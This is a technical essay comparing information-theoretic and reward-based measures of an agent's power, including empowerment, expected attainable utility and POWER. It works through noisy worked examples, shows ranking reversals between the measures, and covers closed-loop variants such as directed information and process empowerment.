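Zero-error capacity is a poor general measure of power. Points that slip one time in a million would score 0, the same as points that don't respond to the driver at all. Zero-error capacity also doesn't solve the problem with the typewriter and the two doors, because their scores stay the same. An error here means that the receiver misidentifies the action. A typist who wants a Q but gets an R after pressing Q has made no error if the receiver can tell which key was pressed.

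This distinction disappears in a deterministic environment. Each choice produces exactly one outcome, so an agent that can select an effect can also select an outcome.

### What high attainment guarantees

If an agent can attain each of several mutually exclusive outcomes with high probability, its empowerment must be high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this using Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an observer can be about something they usually guess correctly. However, high empowerment doesn't imply that an agent can attain particular outcomes.

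Suppose there are N such outcomes, and an agent that pursues one of them fails with probability e. Someone picks one of the N at random as the agent's goal. An observer sees what happens and guesses that the agent wanted whichever outcome occurred, so the guess is wrong with probability at most e. The observer's remaining uncertainty about the goal has two sources. There is uncertainty about whether the guess is right, which is at most h(e) bits. If the guess is wrong, there is also uncertainty about which of the other N − 1 outcomes was the goal, which adds at most e log₂(N − 1) bits on average. The observer started with log₂ N bits of uncertainty, so they have learned at least

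B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

The goal can affect the outcome only through the agent's actions, so the channel from actions to outcomes must be able to carry at least B bits. Empowerment is therefore at least B. The formula applies when the success rate is at least 1/N, the rate of a random guess. Below that rate, the guaranteed minimum is 0.

With two outcomes and a 90% success rate, B is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, which is the minimum capacity guaranteed for the interface that works nine times in ten. With 100 outcomes and the same success rate, B is 5.51 bits out of a possible 6.64.

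The outcomes that channel capacity counts have to be mutually exclusive. The passenger on the random circular train is certain to visit all ten stations eventually, but has no empowerment. An observer who sees the train visit every station learns nothing about which one the passenger wanted.

High capacity does not imply that an agent can reliably select outcomes. The typewriter's capacity is 3.70 bits, the same as if the typist could choose among 13 outcomes with certainty, but the typist can attain each letter only half the time. With N = 26 and e = 0.5, the Fano bound guarantees only 1.38 bits. The bound is this low because it must hold even when a failed press is equally likely to print any of the other 25 letters, which is the least informative kind of error and gives a capacity of exactly 1.38 bits. On the original typewriter, a failed press always prints the next letter, so an observer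 can infer much more about which key was pressed, but the typist gets the wanted letter no more often.

### What high capacity guarantees

High capacity guarantees something only about attainment in total. This guarantee follows from a geometric description of empowerment that Ji and colleagues prove. For any reference distribution q over end states, each action's distance from q is the relative entropy of its results, Σ p(s′ | a) log₂(p(s′ | a)/q(s′)). The largest of these distances is at least the capacity, and equals it for the best choice of q.

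Now let M(s′) be the highest probability with which any action leads to s′, and let Z be the sum of M(s′) over all end states. Choose q(s′) = M(s′)/Z. No action makes any end state more than Z times as likely as q does, so no distance exceeds log₂ Z. Therefore

C ≤ log₂ Σ M(s′)

If an agent has C bits of empowerment, its attainment probabilities add up to at least 2^C. The typewriter has 3.70 bits, so its total is at least 13. That total could come from 13 letters with probability 1 each or 26 letters with probability 1/2 each.

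| Situation | Outcomes | Probability of attaining each | Fano lower bound (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Upper bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points that slip one time in ten | 2 | 0.9 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.848 |
| Typewriter, errors print the next letter | 26 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Typewriter, errors print any other letter | 26 | 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 3.70 |
| Two doors, 100 states behind each | 200 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 1 | 1 |

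The two typewriters give the same probability of attaining every letter, so a score based only on those probabilities is the same for both. With an exponent of 1, for example, individual power would be 3.70 bits for each. Expected attainable utility is 0.869 when errors print the next letter and 0.722 when they could print any other letter, because the typist can limit the harm from errors only in the first case, by choosing a good letter that is followed by another good one.

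The upper bound assumes that the agent knows what each action does and picks the best one. It therefore doesn't contradict the result about rewired interfaces, where a person who kept acting as before achieved none of their goals. The total also includes end states that are irrelevant to every goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues separate two reasons why an outcome may not reveal a person's goal. "Aliasing" means that different goals lead to the same behaviour, and "ambiguity" means that different behaviours lead to the same result. Suppose a person's goal is equally likely to be any of the 200 states behind the two doors. An observer starts with 7.64 bits of uncertainty about the goal and learns 1 bit from the result. Aliasing accounts for the other 6.64 bits, since 100 different goals lead the person to choose the same door. Making the doors more reliable wouldn't help this person, who needs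 some way to influence which ticket they draw.

If the goal is a letter and the typist always presses the key for that letter, the observer lacks 1 bit of information about the goal. This is all due to ambiguity, because two keys could have printed the result. If the typist used only alternate keys, the observer would also lack 1 bit, but because of aliasing, since the typist would press the same key for a B as for an A.

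## Can noise reverse which of two states counts as more powerful?

Two measures can rank the same two situations differently, because a situation can have high capacity without giving the agent any outcome it can rely on. Suppose a driver is at one of two junctions. The reliable junction has two sidings and points that always work. The three-way junction has three sidings, but its points are unreliable, so the cart reaches the intended siding with probability a and each of the other two with probability (1 − a)/2.

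### Three unreliable sidings against two certain ones

Reachability is 3 at the three-way junction for every a strictly between 0 and 1, so it ranks that junction higher throughout this range. This includes a = 1/3, where all three ways of steering have the same effect, so the driver has no control.

For expected attainable utility, it helps to describe the same points differently. They work with probability k, and otherwise the cart goes to one of the three sidings at random, possibly the intended one. The two descriptions match when a = k + (1 − k)/3. When the points work, the driver gets the best of three independent uniform rewards, 3/4 on average. Otherwise the average is 1/2. So

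U = 1/2 + k/4 = 3(1 + a)/8

The reliable junction has a utility of 2/3. The three-way junction has a higher utility when k exceeds 2/3, which happens when a is above 7/9 (about 0.778).

By symmetry, the driver achieves the capacity by using the three directions equally often. The entropy of the end state is then log₂ 3. An observer who knows how the driver steered is still uncertain about whether the points obeyed, which is h(a) bits, and in a share 1 − a of trips about which of two wrong sidings the cart reached, which is 1 bit. So

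C = log₂ 3 − h(a) − (1 − a)

This exceeds the reliable junction's 1 bit only when a is above about 0.896.

| Junction | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, two sidings | 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| Three-way, a = 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Three-way, a = 0.6 | 3 | 0.214 | 0.600 |
| Three-way, a = 7/9 | 3 | 0.599 | 0.667 |
| Three-way, a = 0.85 | 3 | 0.825 | 0.694 |
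| Three-way, a = 0.95 | 3 | 1.249 | 0.731 |

For any a between 0.778 and 0.896, expected attainable utility ranks the three-way junction higher and empowerment ranks the reliable junction higher.

The 7/9 threshold holds for any symmetric reward distribution, not only the uniform one. With three rewards, the three gaps between pairs add up to twice the gap between the highest and the lowest. The average gap between highest and lowest is therefore one and a half times the average gap between two rewards, whatever distribution they come from. If that distribution is symmetric, a driver with full control beats the mean reward by half the gap between highest and lowest, on average. Full control over three sidings therefore gains one and a half times as much as full control over two, and points that work two thirds of the time cancel this advantage exactly.

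The three-way junction's advantage in utility is an average over goals, and the reliable junction is worth more under many of them. If all five sidings belong to the same railway and have independent uniform rewards, the three-way junction with a = 0.85 is worth more under only 51% of goals. When a is between 0.778 and about 0.824, the three-way junction has the higher average utility, but the reliable one is worth more under most goals.

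### A hundred unreliable buttons against two certain doors

The lottery room is an exception to the pattern so far, in which empowerment has seemed to penalise noise more heavily. If the chosen button works 30% of the time, its state comes up with probability 0.307 and each of the other 99 with probability 0.007. Empowerment is 1.16 bits, compared with 1 bit for two reliable doors. Expected attainable utility is 0.3 × 100/101 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.647, compared with 0.667 for the doors. The lottery room therefore ranks above the doors by empowerment but below them by expected attainable utility. Under independent uniform rewards, the lottery room is better for about 42% of goals.

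Both comparisons have the same form. The agent chooses one of N possible outcomes, and that outcome happens with probability k. Otherwise, the outcome is drawn uniformly from all N. The table gives the value of k above which each measure ranks the noisy situation higher than a choice between two certain outcomes.

| Number of outcomes N | k needed for higher utility | k needed for higher empowerment |
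|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.407 | 0.531 |
| 37 | 0.352 | 0.352 |
| 100 | 0.340 | 0.270 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.164 |

Utility tolerates more noise than empowerment when there are fewer than about 37 outcomes, and less when there are more. The utility threshold never falls below 1/3, because even the best of a million rewards can't exceed 1, and a driver who gets it a third of the time and the average of 1/2 otherwise earns only 2/3. The empowerment threshold has no such floor. With about 26,000 outcomes, controlling one press in ten gives more empowerment than two certain doors.

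### The set of distributions an agent can produce

Each action gives a probability distribution over the three end states, which can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty of one state, and the centre represents equal chances of all three. The two actions at the reliable junction are two of the corners. By choosing between them with a weighted coin, the driver can produce any distribution on the edge that joins them, and no others. The three actions at the three-way junction are the corners of a smaller triangle inside the large one, with the same centre and k times the size.

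The set has this shape in longer problems too. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each state. Any mixture of achievable distributions can also be achieved by a single policy that looks only at the current state, so the achievable distributions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. For every reward function that depends only on the state, some corner of the polytope is optimal, and every corner is optimal for some such reward function.

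All three measures are properties of this set.

Support reachability is the number of states that have positive probability under at least one distribution in the set. It depends on whether the set stays on the boundary of the large triangle or enters the interior, not on the set's size. Shrinking the set to its central point would leave the count at 3.

Expected attainable utility measures average width. For a reward function r, each distribution p has the expected reward Σ p(s′) r(s′), and the width of the set in the direction of r is the difference between the highest and lowest expected rewards in the set. Independent uniform rewards are as likely to be r as 1 − r, and replacing r by 1 − r turns the worst choice into the best one. The average maximum and the average minimum therefore add up to 1, which gives

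U = 1/2 + (average width)/2

The edge for the reliable junction has an average width of 1/3, and the full triangle's is 1/2. Scaling a set by a factor k multiplies its width by k in every direction, so the triangle has the same average width as the edge when it is shrunk by k = 2/3.

The long-run measure POWER has the same form. Turner and colleagues define it as the average, over reward functions, of the largest product of a visit distribution and the rewards, after removing the agent's present state and rescaling. They prove that POWER can't exceed the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward in any state. A state reaches this limit if the agent can move from it to any state in one step with certainty and stay there, in which case the set fills the whole triangle.

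The measures can rank two states in opposite orders only when neither state's set contains the other's, because a set that contains another can't touch fewer states, be narrower or have a smaller radius. Neither the edge nor the shrunken triangle contains the other, since the edge reaches two corners that the triangle doesn't, and the triangle extends in a direction that the edge doesn't.

### Empowerment as a radius

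To measure the radius of the set, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy, takes the place of ordinary distance:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s′) log₂(p(s′)/q(s′))

The logarithm measures how much more likely each outcome is under p than under q, and the formula averages this over outcomes drawn from p. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are the same, and infinite if an outcome possible under p has probability 0 under q. D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, so the divergence is only loosely a distance.

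The radius comes from choosing a central distribution q so that the furthest distribution in the set is as near as possible. Ji and colleagues prove, as Theorem 4.1 of their paper, that empowerment equals this radius:

Empowerment(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q)

P(s) is the set of distributions the agent can produce from state s. In the paper's version, the input to the channel is a "skill", which is a policy that can react to events, and the output is the state at a random stopping time. The proof also works when the input is a single action.

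The main step is a game in which one player chooses a mix of actions to maximise the average divergence from q, and the other chooses q to minimise it. If the player choosing q moves second, the best reply to any mix is that mix's own average outcome, by Gibbs' inequality. The average divergence is then the mutual information, so the first player picks the mix that maximises it and gets the capacity. If the player choosing q moves first, the other player puts all the weight on the action whose outcomes diverge most from q, and the result is the radius. The average divergence is concave in the mix and convex in q, so by the minimax theorem the order of moves doesn't matter, and the capacity equals the radius. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives this short argument.

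Ji and colleagues extend this from a fixed list of actions to the whole polytope. A skill affects the end state only through the distribution it produces, so choosing skills and their probabilities amounts to choosing weights for points in P(s). They also show that in any optimal mix, the average distribution is the centre, and every skill in use produces a distribution that is a corner of the set and lies exactly one radius from the centre.

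The equality is much older than its use for empowerment. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits it to Gallager and Ryabko, and the interpretation as a radius to Csiszár. According to *The Renyi Capacity and Center* (2016), Kemperman proved it for general sets of probability distributions, and his approach suggests a meaning for capacity that doesn't depend on sending messages. The radius interpretation suits a measure of power better than one based on coding over many uses of a channel, because the radius describes a single attempt.

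Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in small gridworlds. In an open five-by-five room, the central cell had the highest empowerment. In a room where a key opened extra areas, an agent seeking high empowerment fetched the key and then went to the centre. These results fit the idea that empowered states are central, but moves in these grids never failed, so the experiments don't test how noise changes the ranking of states.

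### Why the two reversals go in opposite directions

The noisy situations differ from two certain outcomes in two respects. Without noise, their sets would be larger, and noise shrinks them.

| Situation | Average width, no noise | Average width, with noise | Radius, no noise (bits) | Radius, with noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1 | 1 |
| Three outcomes, a = 0.85 | 0.500 | 0.388 | 1.585 | 0.825 |
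| 100 outcomes, k = 0.3 | 0.980 | 0.294 | 6.644 | 1.160 |

Shrinking always reduces the radius by a larger proportion than the width. The three-outcome set keeps 78% of its width but only 52% of its radius, and the 100-outcome set keeps 30% of its width but only 17% of its radius. With three outcomes, the noiseless set has nearly the same advantage over the edge on both measures, with 1.5 times the width and 1.585 times the radius, so the greater loss of radius decides the comparison. With 100 outcomes, the noiseless set has 2.9 times the edge's width but 6.6 times its radius, which more than offsets the greater loss of radius.

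Ji and colleagues also prove an identity that shows how failures affect the radius. Suppose an agent restarts from the same state until it reaches a particular end state. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average. Empowerment is the average reduction in the logarithm of this expected number when the agent commits to one action instead of drawing a new one for each attempt. The average is taken over the actions and outcomes that actually occur.

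| Situation | Intended outcome: attempts when drawing anew and when committed | Contribution of each success (bits) | Other outcomes: attempts when drawing anew and when committed | Contribution of each failure (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain outcomes | 2 and 1 | 1.00 | None | None |
| Three outcomes, a = 0.85 | 3 and 1.2 | 1.35 | 3 and 13.3 | −2.15 |
| 100 outcomes, k = 0.3 | 100 and 3.3 | 4.94 | 100 and 143 | −0.51 |

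At the three-way junction, only 15% of trips go to a wrong siding, but each one counts as −2.15 bits toward empowerment, because steering had made that siding much less likely than usual. In the lottery room, 69% of presses lead to some other state, but each counts as only about −0.5 bits, because pressing the button had hardly changed that state's probability. The rare successes there add almost 5 bits each. Expected attainable utility treats failures the same way in both situations. Whenever chance determines the outcome, the agent gets an average reward instead of the best one.

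### Corners that the radius ignores

A radius depends only on the points furthest from the centre, while average width depends on every corner, since each corner is the best choice for some goals.

Suppose a driver can steer a cart to the left or right siding, but one time in ten it rolls into a depot instead. Empowerment is 0.9 bits and expected attainable utility is 0.650. Now suppose there is also a lever that sends the cart to the depot half of the time and to each siding a quarter of the time. Steering left or right has a divergence of 0.9 bits from the central distribution, which gives each siding a probability of 0.45 and the depot 0.1. The lever's divergence from it is only 0.74 bits. Because this is below 0.9 bits, the best mix of actions never uses the lever. Empowerment therefore stays at 0.9 bits, although the driver can now raise the depot's probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

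Pulling the lever is the best choice for about a fifth of goals, and expected attainable utility rises to 0.671. Empowerment starts to rise only when pulling the lever has about a 0.55 probability of leading to the depot.

Eysenbach and colleagues found this effect in skill-learning algorithms that maximise mutual information. In one of their three-state examples, the algorithm learns only two distinct skills, because adding another corner would lower the average divergence. They prove that, barring ties, the number of distinct skills can't exceed the number of states, but the polytope can have as many corners as there are ways to assign an action to every state. An agent that picks the best of its learned skills can therefore earn far less than the best achievable reward for many goals.

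This case requires noise that sometimes sends the cart to the depot by accident when the driver steers, so an observer who sees the cart there learns less about whether the driver pulled the lever. If the lever led to a state that steering could never reach, that state would have probability 0 under the old centre. The lever's divergence would then be infinite, and the best mix would have to include the lever.

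### A published reversal and its assumption about rewards

Ji and colleagues give their own example of a reversal. From one starting state, the agent can reach either of two outcomes with certainty. From the other, it can aim for any of three outcomes, reaching the one it aims for with probability 23/30 and each of the other two with probability 7/60. Empowerment is 1 bit for the first state and 0.568 bits for the second. They report that the agent nevertheless adapts better to a new reward function from the three-outcome state, meaning that its best skill gets more reward on average.

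But 23/30 is about 0.767, just below the threshold of 7/9 (about 0.778). Under independent uniform rewards, expected attainable utility is 0.667 for the state with two certain outcomes and 0.663 for the state with three outcomes at this reliability, so it ranks the states in the same order as empowerment.

The difference comes from the distribution of rewards. Ji and colleagues use normally distributed rewards whose variance grows as the states are divided more finely. In this example, they set the variance separately for each starting state, equal to its number of outcomes. Rewards therefore vary more when there are more outcomes, with variance 2 for two outcomes and 3 for three.

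| Distribution of rewards | Two certain outcomes | Three outcomes at 23/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance equal to the number of outcomes | 0.798 | 0.953 |
| Normal, variance 1 in both | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.663 |

With equal variances, noise doesn't reverse which state counts as more powerful. When the variance grows with the number of outcomes, the threshold for higher utility falls from 0.778 to 0.696, so 23/30 (about 0.767) is above the threshold instead of below it.

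The growing variance is hard to justify here because Ji and colleagues introduce the example as two starting states in the same world. The rewards for all five outcomes would then come from one goal distribution, and they would have equal variances if the outcomes had equal shares of the reference distribution.

The general claim that information and reward can rank states differently doesn't depend on the choice of variance. If the three outcomes had a reliability of 0.85 instead of 23/30, the order would flip even with the variance kept at 1, because the values would be 0.564 for two certain outcomes and 0.656 for the three.

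### A lower bound is not a ranking

The lower bound that mutual information places on reward is Theorem 4.3 of Ji and colleagues' paper. Let J be the average, over goals, of the expected reward from the agent's best skill. If rewards are normal with the variance described above, and I is the mutual information between skill and end state in nats, then

J ≥ I/(c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

This is the guarantee of 0.344 per bit that applied to the two doors. When the skills and their probabilities achieve the capacity, I equals the empowerment.

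The proof first compares any skill with the average of all the skills. An agent that can pick whichever of the two earns more gains half the average gap between their rewards. When rewards are normally distributed, this gain is the Euclidean distance between the two distributions, weighted by the reference distribution, divided by √(2π). The best skill earns at least as much as the better of the two, so J is at least this large, and the same bound holds with the root-mean-square distance over all skills. The second step shows that mutual information can't exceed c times that root-mean-square distance. Skills that an observer can tell apart must therefore be some distance apart, which guarantees some gain in reward.

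This argument sets no upper limit on what an agent with little information can earn. For two certain outcomes, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.344, and the true value is 0.798. For three outcomes at 23/30, the lower bound is 0.195 and the true value is 0.953. Both bounds hold, but the state with the lower bound of 0.195 has the higher value. Ranking the states would also require upper bounds close enough to the lower ones that the states' ranges don't overlap. Ji and colleagues say that their result is a bound and not a ranking. The Fano bound of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues is also one-sided, and in their simulations the scores often rank different states as best.

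In Ji and colleagues' experiment with four absorbing states, each action had some extra probability of reaching its own target, called its commitment. As they raised the commitment of all four actions together, the gap between the bound and the true value of J narrowed. The figures below are for the four targets alone, with a reward variance of 4.

| Commitment | Probability of hitting the target | Empowerment (bits) | Guaranteed reward | True value of J | Ratio |
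|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.137 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.208 | 0.071 | 0.686 | 9.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.792 | 0.272 | 1.373 | 5.0 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 2.000 | 0.687 | 2.059 | 3.0 |

The true value is proportional to commitment because it depends on the width of the set. The theorem's guarantee is proportional to the radius, which is roughly proportional to the square of commitment when commitment is low. Even with perfect control, J is three times that guarantee.

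In another experiment, Ji and colleagues kept the actions perfectly reliable and increased the number of targets, which made the bound looser. By the same calculation, the ratio is 2.3 with two targets, 4.3 with ten and 11 with a hundred. They conclude that the bound is most informative when an agent has strong control over relatively few distinguishable regions.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove an equality between information and reward, but for a different problem. An agent starts with one distribution from its set, learns its reward function and may then move to another distribution. Its loss is the reward it still misses compared with the best choice, plus the divergence between the new distribution and the old one. If an adversary chooses the reward function, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is the capacity. The adversary can make rewards so large that missing any of them would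 add more to the loss than moving, so the agent has to move all the way to a corner. The best starting point is the centre, which is one radius from the furthest corner.

In this problem the radius is the furthest the agent might have to move, so a smaller radius is better. It is 1 bit for two certain outcomes and 0.825 bits for three outcomes at a = 0.85. The theorem identifies the best starting distribution within one state's set, and a larger radius doesn't make one state a better place to start than another. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this kind of adaptation as idealised because it assumes that an agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another without learning how.

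## What changes when the agent can see the noise and react?

In the comparison between two and three sidings, the driver acted only once and could not respond to bad luck. When a task takes several steps, the agent may see some of the noise before it has to act. Closed-loop empowerment includes the advantage of reacting to that noise, but open-loop empowerment does not.

### A coin toss in plain view

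Suppose an agent watches a fair coin land on 0 or 1, then picks 0 or 1. The outcome is 0 if the pick matches the coin and 1 if it differs. The measures apply to the agent's position before the toss, and the final state contains only the outcome.

If the agent has to pick its number before seeing the coin, each outcome has probability 1/2 whichever number it picks. The outcome carries no information about the pick, so open-loop empowerment is 0. An agent that sees the coin first can copy it to get a 0 or pick the other number to get a 1. It fully controls the outcome, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

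Expected attainable utility also depends on whether the agent can see the noise before choosing. An agent that must choose first can expect the average of the two rewards, which has a mean of 0.5, while an agent that can react gets the better of the two, which has a mean of 0.667. Empowerment and expected attainable utility therefore agree when both are calculated for the same kind of plan. Without reaction, empowerment is 0 bits and expected attainable utility is 0.5, the same as for a dead end. With reaction, they are 1 bit and 0.667, the same as for two reliable doors.

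Empowerment and POWER disagree when someone compares an empowerment of 0 bits with a POWER of 0.667, which is easy to do by accident. Klyubin and colleagues defined empowerment for a fixed sequence of actions, whereas the optimal value in POWER is a maximum over policies, which choose each action based on the current state. Part of the disagreement in random worlds therefore comes from empowerment's open-loop definition rather than from any difference between information and reward.

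The open-loop score also depends on when the analyst calculates it. Once the coin has landed, it is part of the starting state, and open-loop empowerment is 1 bit. The toss therefore appears to give the agent power, even though the agent could already select either outcome before the toss.

Leaving the coin on the table also changes the open-loop score, because the final state then includes both the coin and the outcome, and anyone who sees both can work out which option the agent picked.

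| Final state records | Agent | Reachability | Empowerment (bits) | Expected attainable utility, goals about the outcome only | Expected attainable utility, separate reward for every final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Fixes its pick | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Outcome | Reacts | 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Outcome and coin | Fixes its pick | 4 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.617 |
| Outcome and coin | Reacts | 4 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

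When the final state includes the coin's result, being able to react to the coin doesn't increase empowerment, but it still helps under either set of goals. An agent that picks before seeing the coin already has 1 bit of empowerment, yet it gets the outcome it wants only half the time. The noise is private, as in the example of the two doors with numbered tickets, because each pick leads to its own pair of final states and the coin determines which of the two occurs.

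### Choosing a rule instead of a symbol

In communication theory the same problem arises when a sender can see the current condition of the channel and the receiver can't. Shannon (1958), in *Channels with Side Information at the Transmitter*, found the capacity when the sender learns the condition just before choosing each symbol. *The Role of Side Information in Communication and Data Compression* states his result as

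C = max over p(t) of I(T; Y)

Here Y is the received symbol and T is a function from channel conditions to input symbols. The sender chooses a rule that gives a symbol for every condition, and the capacity is that of the channel from rules to received symbols. In the coin example, the coin is the condition, the pick is the symbol and the outcome is what the receiver gets. There are four rules:

| Rule | Pick if the coin shows 0 | Pick if the coin shows 1 | Probability of outcome 0 | Probability of outcome 1 |
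|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copy the coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oppose the coin | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Open-loop empowerment is the capacity of the first two rows, which is 0. The whole table has a capacity of 1 bit, which the agent achieves by copying half the time and opposing half the time.

The table is an ordinary channel, so the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm still works, but the number of rows grows quickly. With four possible moves and 100 visible conditions, the table would have one row for each of 4¹⁰⁰ rules, or about 10⁶⁰ rows.

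The table also covers an agent that misreads the coin one time in ten. Copying then gives outcome 0 with probability 0.9. Empowerment is 0.531 bits and expected attainable utility is 0.633, both the same as for points that slip one time in ten.

In Shannon's problem, the channel's condition doesn't depend on what the sender did before. But an agent's earlier actions affect which states it sees later, so a rule for a longer task has to be a whole policy. Researchers have extended empowerment to policies in several ways, using different choices of channel input and output.

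### Options that end in a state

Gregor and colleagues treat the input as an option, meaning a policy with a rule for when to stop, and the output as the state where the option ends. In the coin example, the options "copy" and "oppose" always lead to different outcomes, so empowerment is 1 bit.

A "dangerous" gridworld shows how badly fixed action sequences can do. A narrow corridor leads to an open square coloured like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any unsafe action sends the agent to a corner of the corridor, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Because safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was, an agent that follows a fixed sequence soon loses track of which colour it is on and makes an unsafe move.

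Gregor and colleagues computed open-loop empowerment exactly for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and their algorithm learned options that did so. The number of cells within reach can grow quadratically with the option's length, but closed-loop empowerment is roughly the logarithm of that number, so it grows much more slowly than the quadratic rate they report.

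They also trained open-loop and closed-loop agents in ordinary grids where a random push followed each move. The open-loop agent's network received only the first and last states. The table gives the empowerment estimates as equivalent numbers of reliably reachable states.

| World | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid, size 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open grid, size 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
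| Open grid, size 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms, size 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

In the largest world, the closed-loop estimate is 5.5 bits and the open-loop estimate is 2.2 bits, a difference equivalent to almost ten times as many distinguishable outcomes. These are learned estimates and may be biased, so the exact ratios matter less than the fact that the closed-loop estimate is consistently higher.

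Measuring empowerment over options doesn't make noise count as control just because the agent can see it. In another of their experiments, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one, and the environment then drew a random image of the chosen digit. There were 60,000² possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits. With policies of ten actions, the agent's estimated empowerment was equivalent to 99.5 states, close to the number of digit pairs.

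Closed-loop measures can credit an agent with reactions it doesn't know. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that their reader has the power to win. They define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. Under this variant, an agent that can see the coin but hasn't worked out the matching rule would score 0.5 instead of 0.667. Gregor and colleagues similarly want empowerment to count only options that the agent has learned to use, so both measures can be corrected in this way.

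### Directed information

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990, directed information. The input is the person's actions, each chosen in view of everything that has happened so far, and the output is the whole trajectory of states:

I(A → ξ) = Σ I(A₁, ..., Aₜ; Sₜ | S₀, ..., Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t

Each term measures how much knowing the actions up to step t reduces uncertainty about the new state when the earlier states are already known. Closed-loop empowerment is the largest value the sum can take across all ways of choosing actions.

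Ordinary mutual information between actions and trajectory is the wrong measure for a reacting agent, because the agent's actions depend on the states as well as affecting them. Suppose the agent copies the coin by pressing a button that isn't connected to anything. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the presses depend on how the coin landed. But the directed information is 0, because the presses give no information about any later state.

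When the pick works, the coin's landing adds nothing to the sum, since no action affects it. The outcome can add as much as 1 bit, because someone who knows how the coin landed can work out the pick from the outcome. The maximum is therefore 1 bit. An agent can reach it by picking at random without looking at the coin, even though it then has no control over whether its pick matches the coin. The coin is part of the trajectory, so the output always includes it, as in the example where the coin stays on the table.

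An agent that always copies the coin always gets the outcome it wants, but it generates no directed information because the coin already determines its picks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe maximising directed information and pursuing a goal as opposite activities, because maximising requires random choices and a competent pursuer avoids them. If an observer thinks the agent is equally likely to want a match or a mismatch, the picks become unpredictable to the observer and carry 1 bit of directed information, all of it about the goal. They prove that, in general, directed information equals goal revelation when the agent pursues each goal without randomising.

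This closed-loop empowerment is never lower than a version based on fixed action sequences or on the final state alone. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it the most generous measure of the influence available to a person. They use it because the person in their model sees the state while acting.

### Process empowerment

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, keep the final state as the output but add the states along the way to the input:

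max over policies of I(final state; intermediate states and actions)

In the coin example, the coin and the pick together determine the outcome, so their mutual information with the outcome equals the outcome's entropy, which has a maximum of 1 bit. An agent that picks 0 every time also gets 1 bit. So does an agent whose pick has no effect, if the outcome repeats the coin. Because the input includes the coin, process empowerment counts the coin's influence on the outcome the same way as the agent's.

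The lottery room is a more extreme case. Over one step there are no intermediate states, and process empowerment is 0. If the agent then stays in the state it drew for a second step, that state is part of the input and determines the final state, so process empowerment is 6.64 bits. Scores based on the spread of end states gave the same result.

Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, process empowerment, includes process noise. They describe a purer version that keeps the reacting policies but counts only the information that the actions carry about the final state. They didn't adopt it because they had no convenient algorithm for it, whereas they could compute process empowerment with an extended Blahut–Arimoto procedure that updates one policy per time step.

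The purer version would fail in the coin example. If the agent copies and opposes the coin equally often, its pick alone carries no information about the outcome, and no other way of reacting raises this information above about 0.12 bits. The agent controls the outcome through how its pick depends on the coin, which a list of picks doesn't record. Shannon's rules and Gregor and colleagues' options include that dependence because the input is the whole policy.

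The table compares the versions in the coin example when the final state records only the outcome. In the last column, the outcome matches the coin whatever the agent picks.

| Measure | Input | Output | Agent may react | Agent ignores the coin | Pick has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original empowerment (bits) | Pick fixed in advance | Outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment over options (bits) | Policy | Outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
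| Directed information, maximum (bits) | Picks made in view of the coin | Coin and outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Process empowerment (bits) | Coin and pick | Outcome | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected attainable utility | | | 0.667 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Only empowerment over options follows the same pattern as expected attainable utility.

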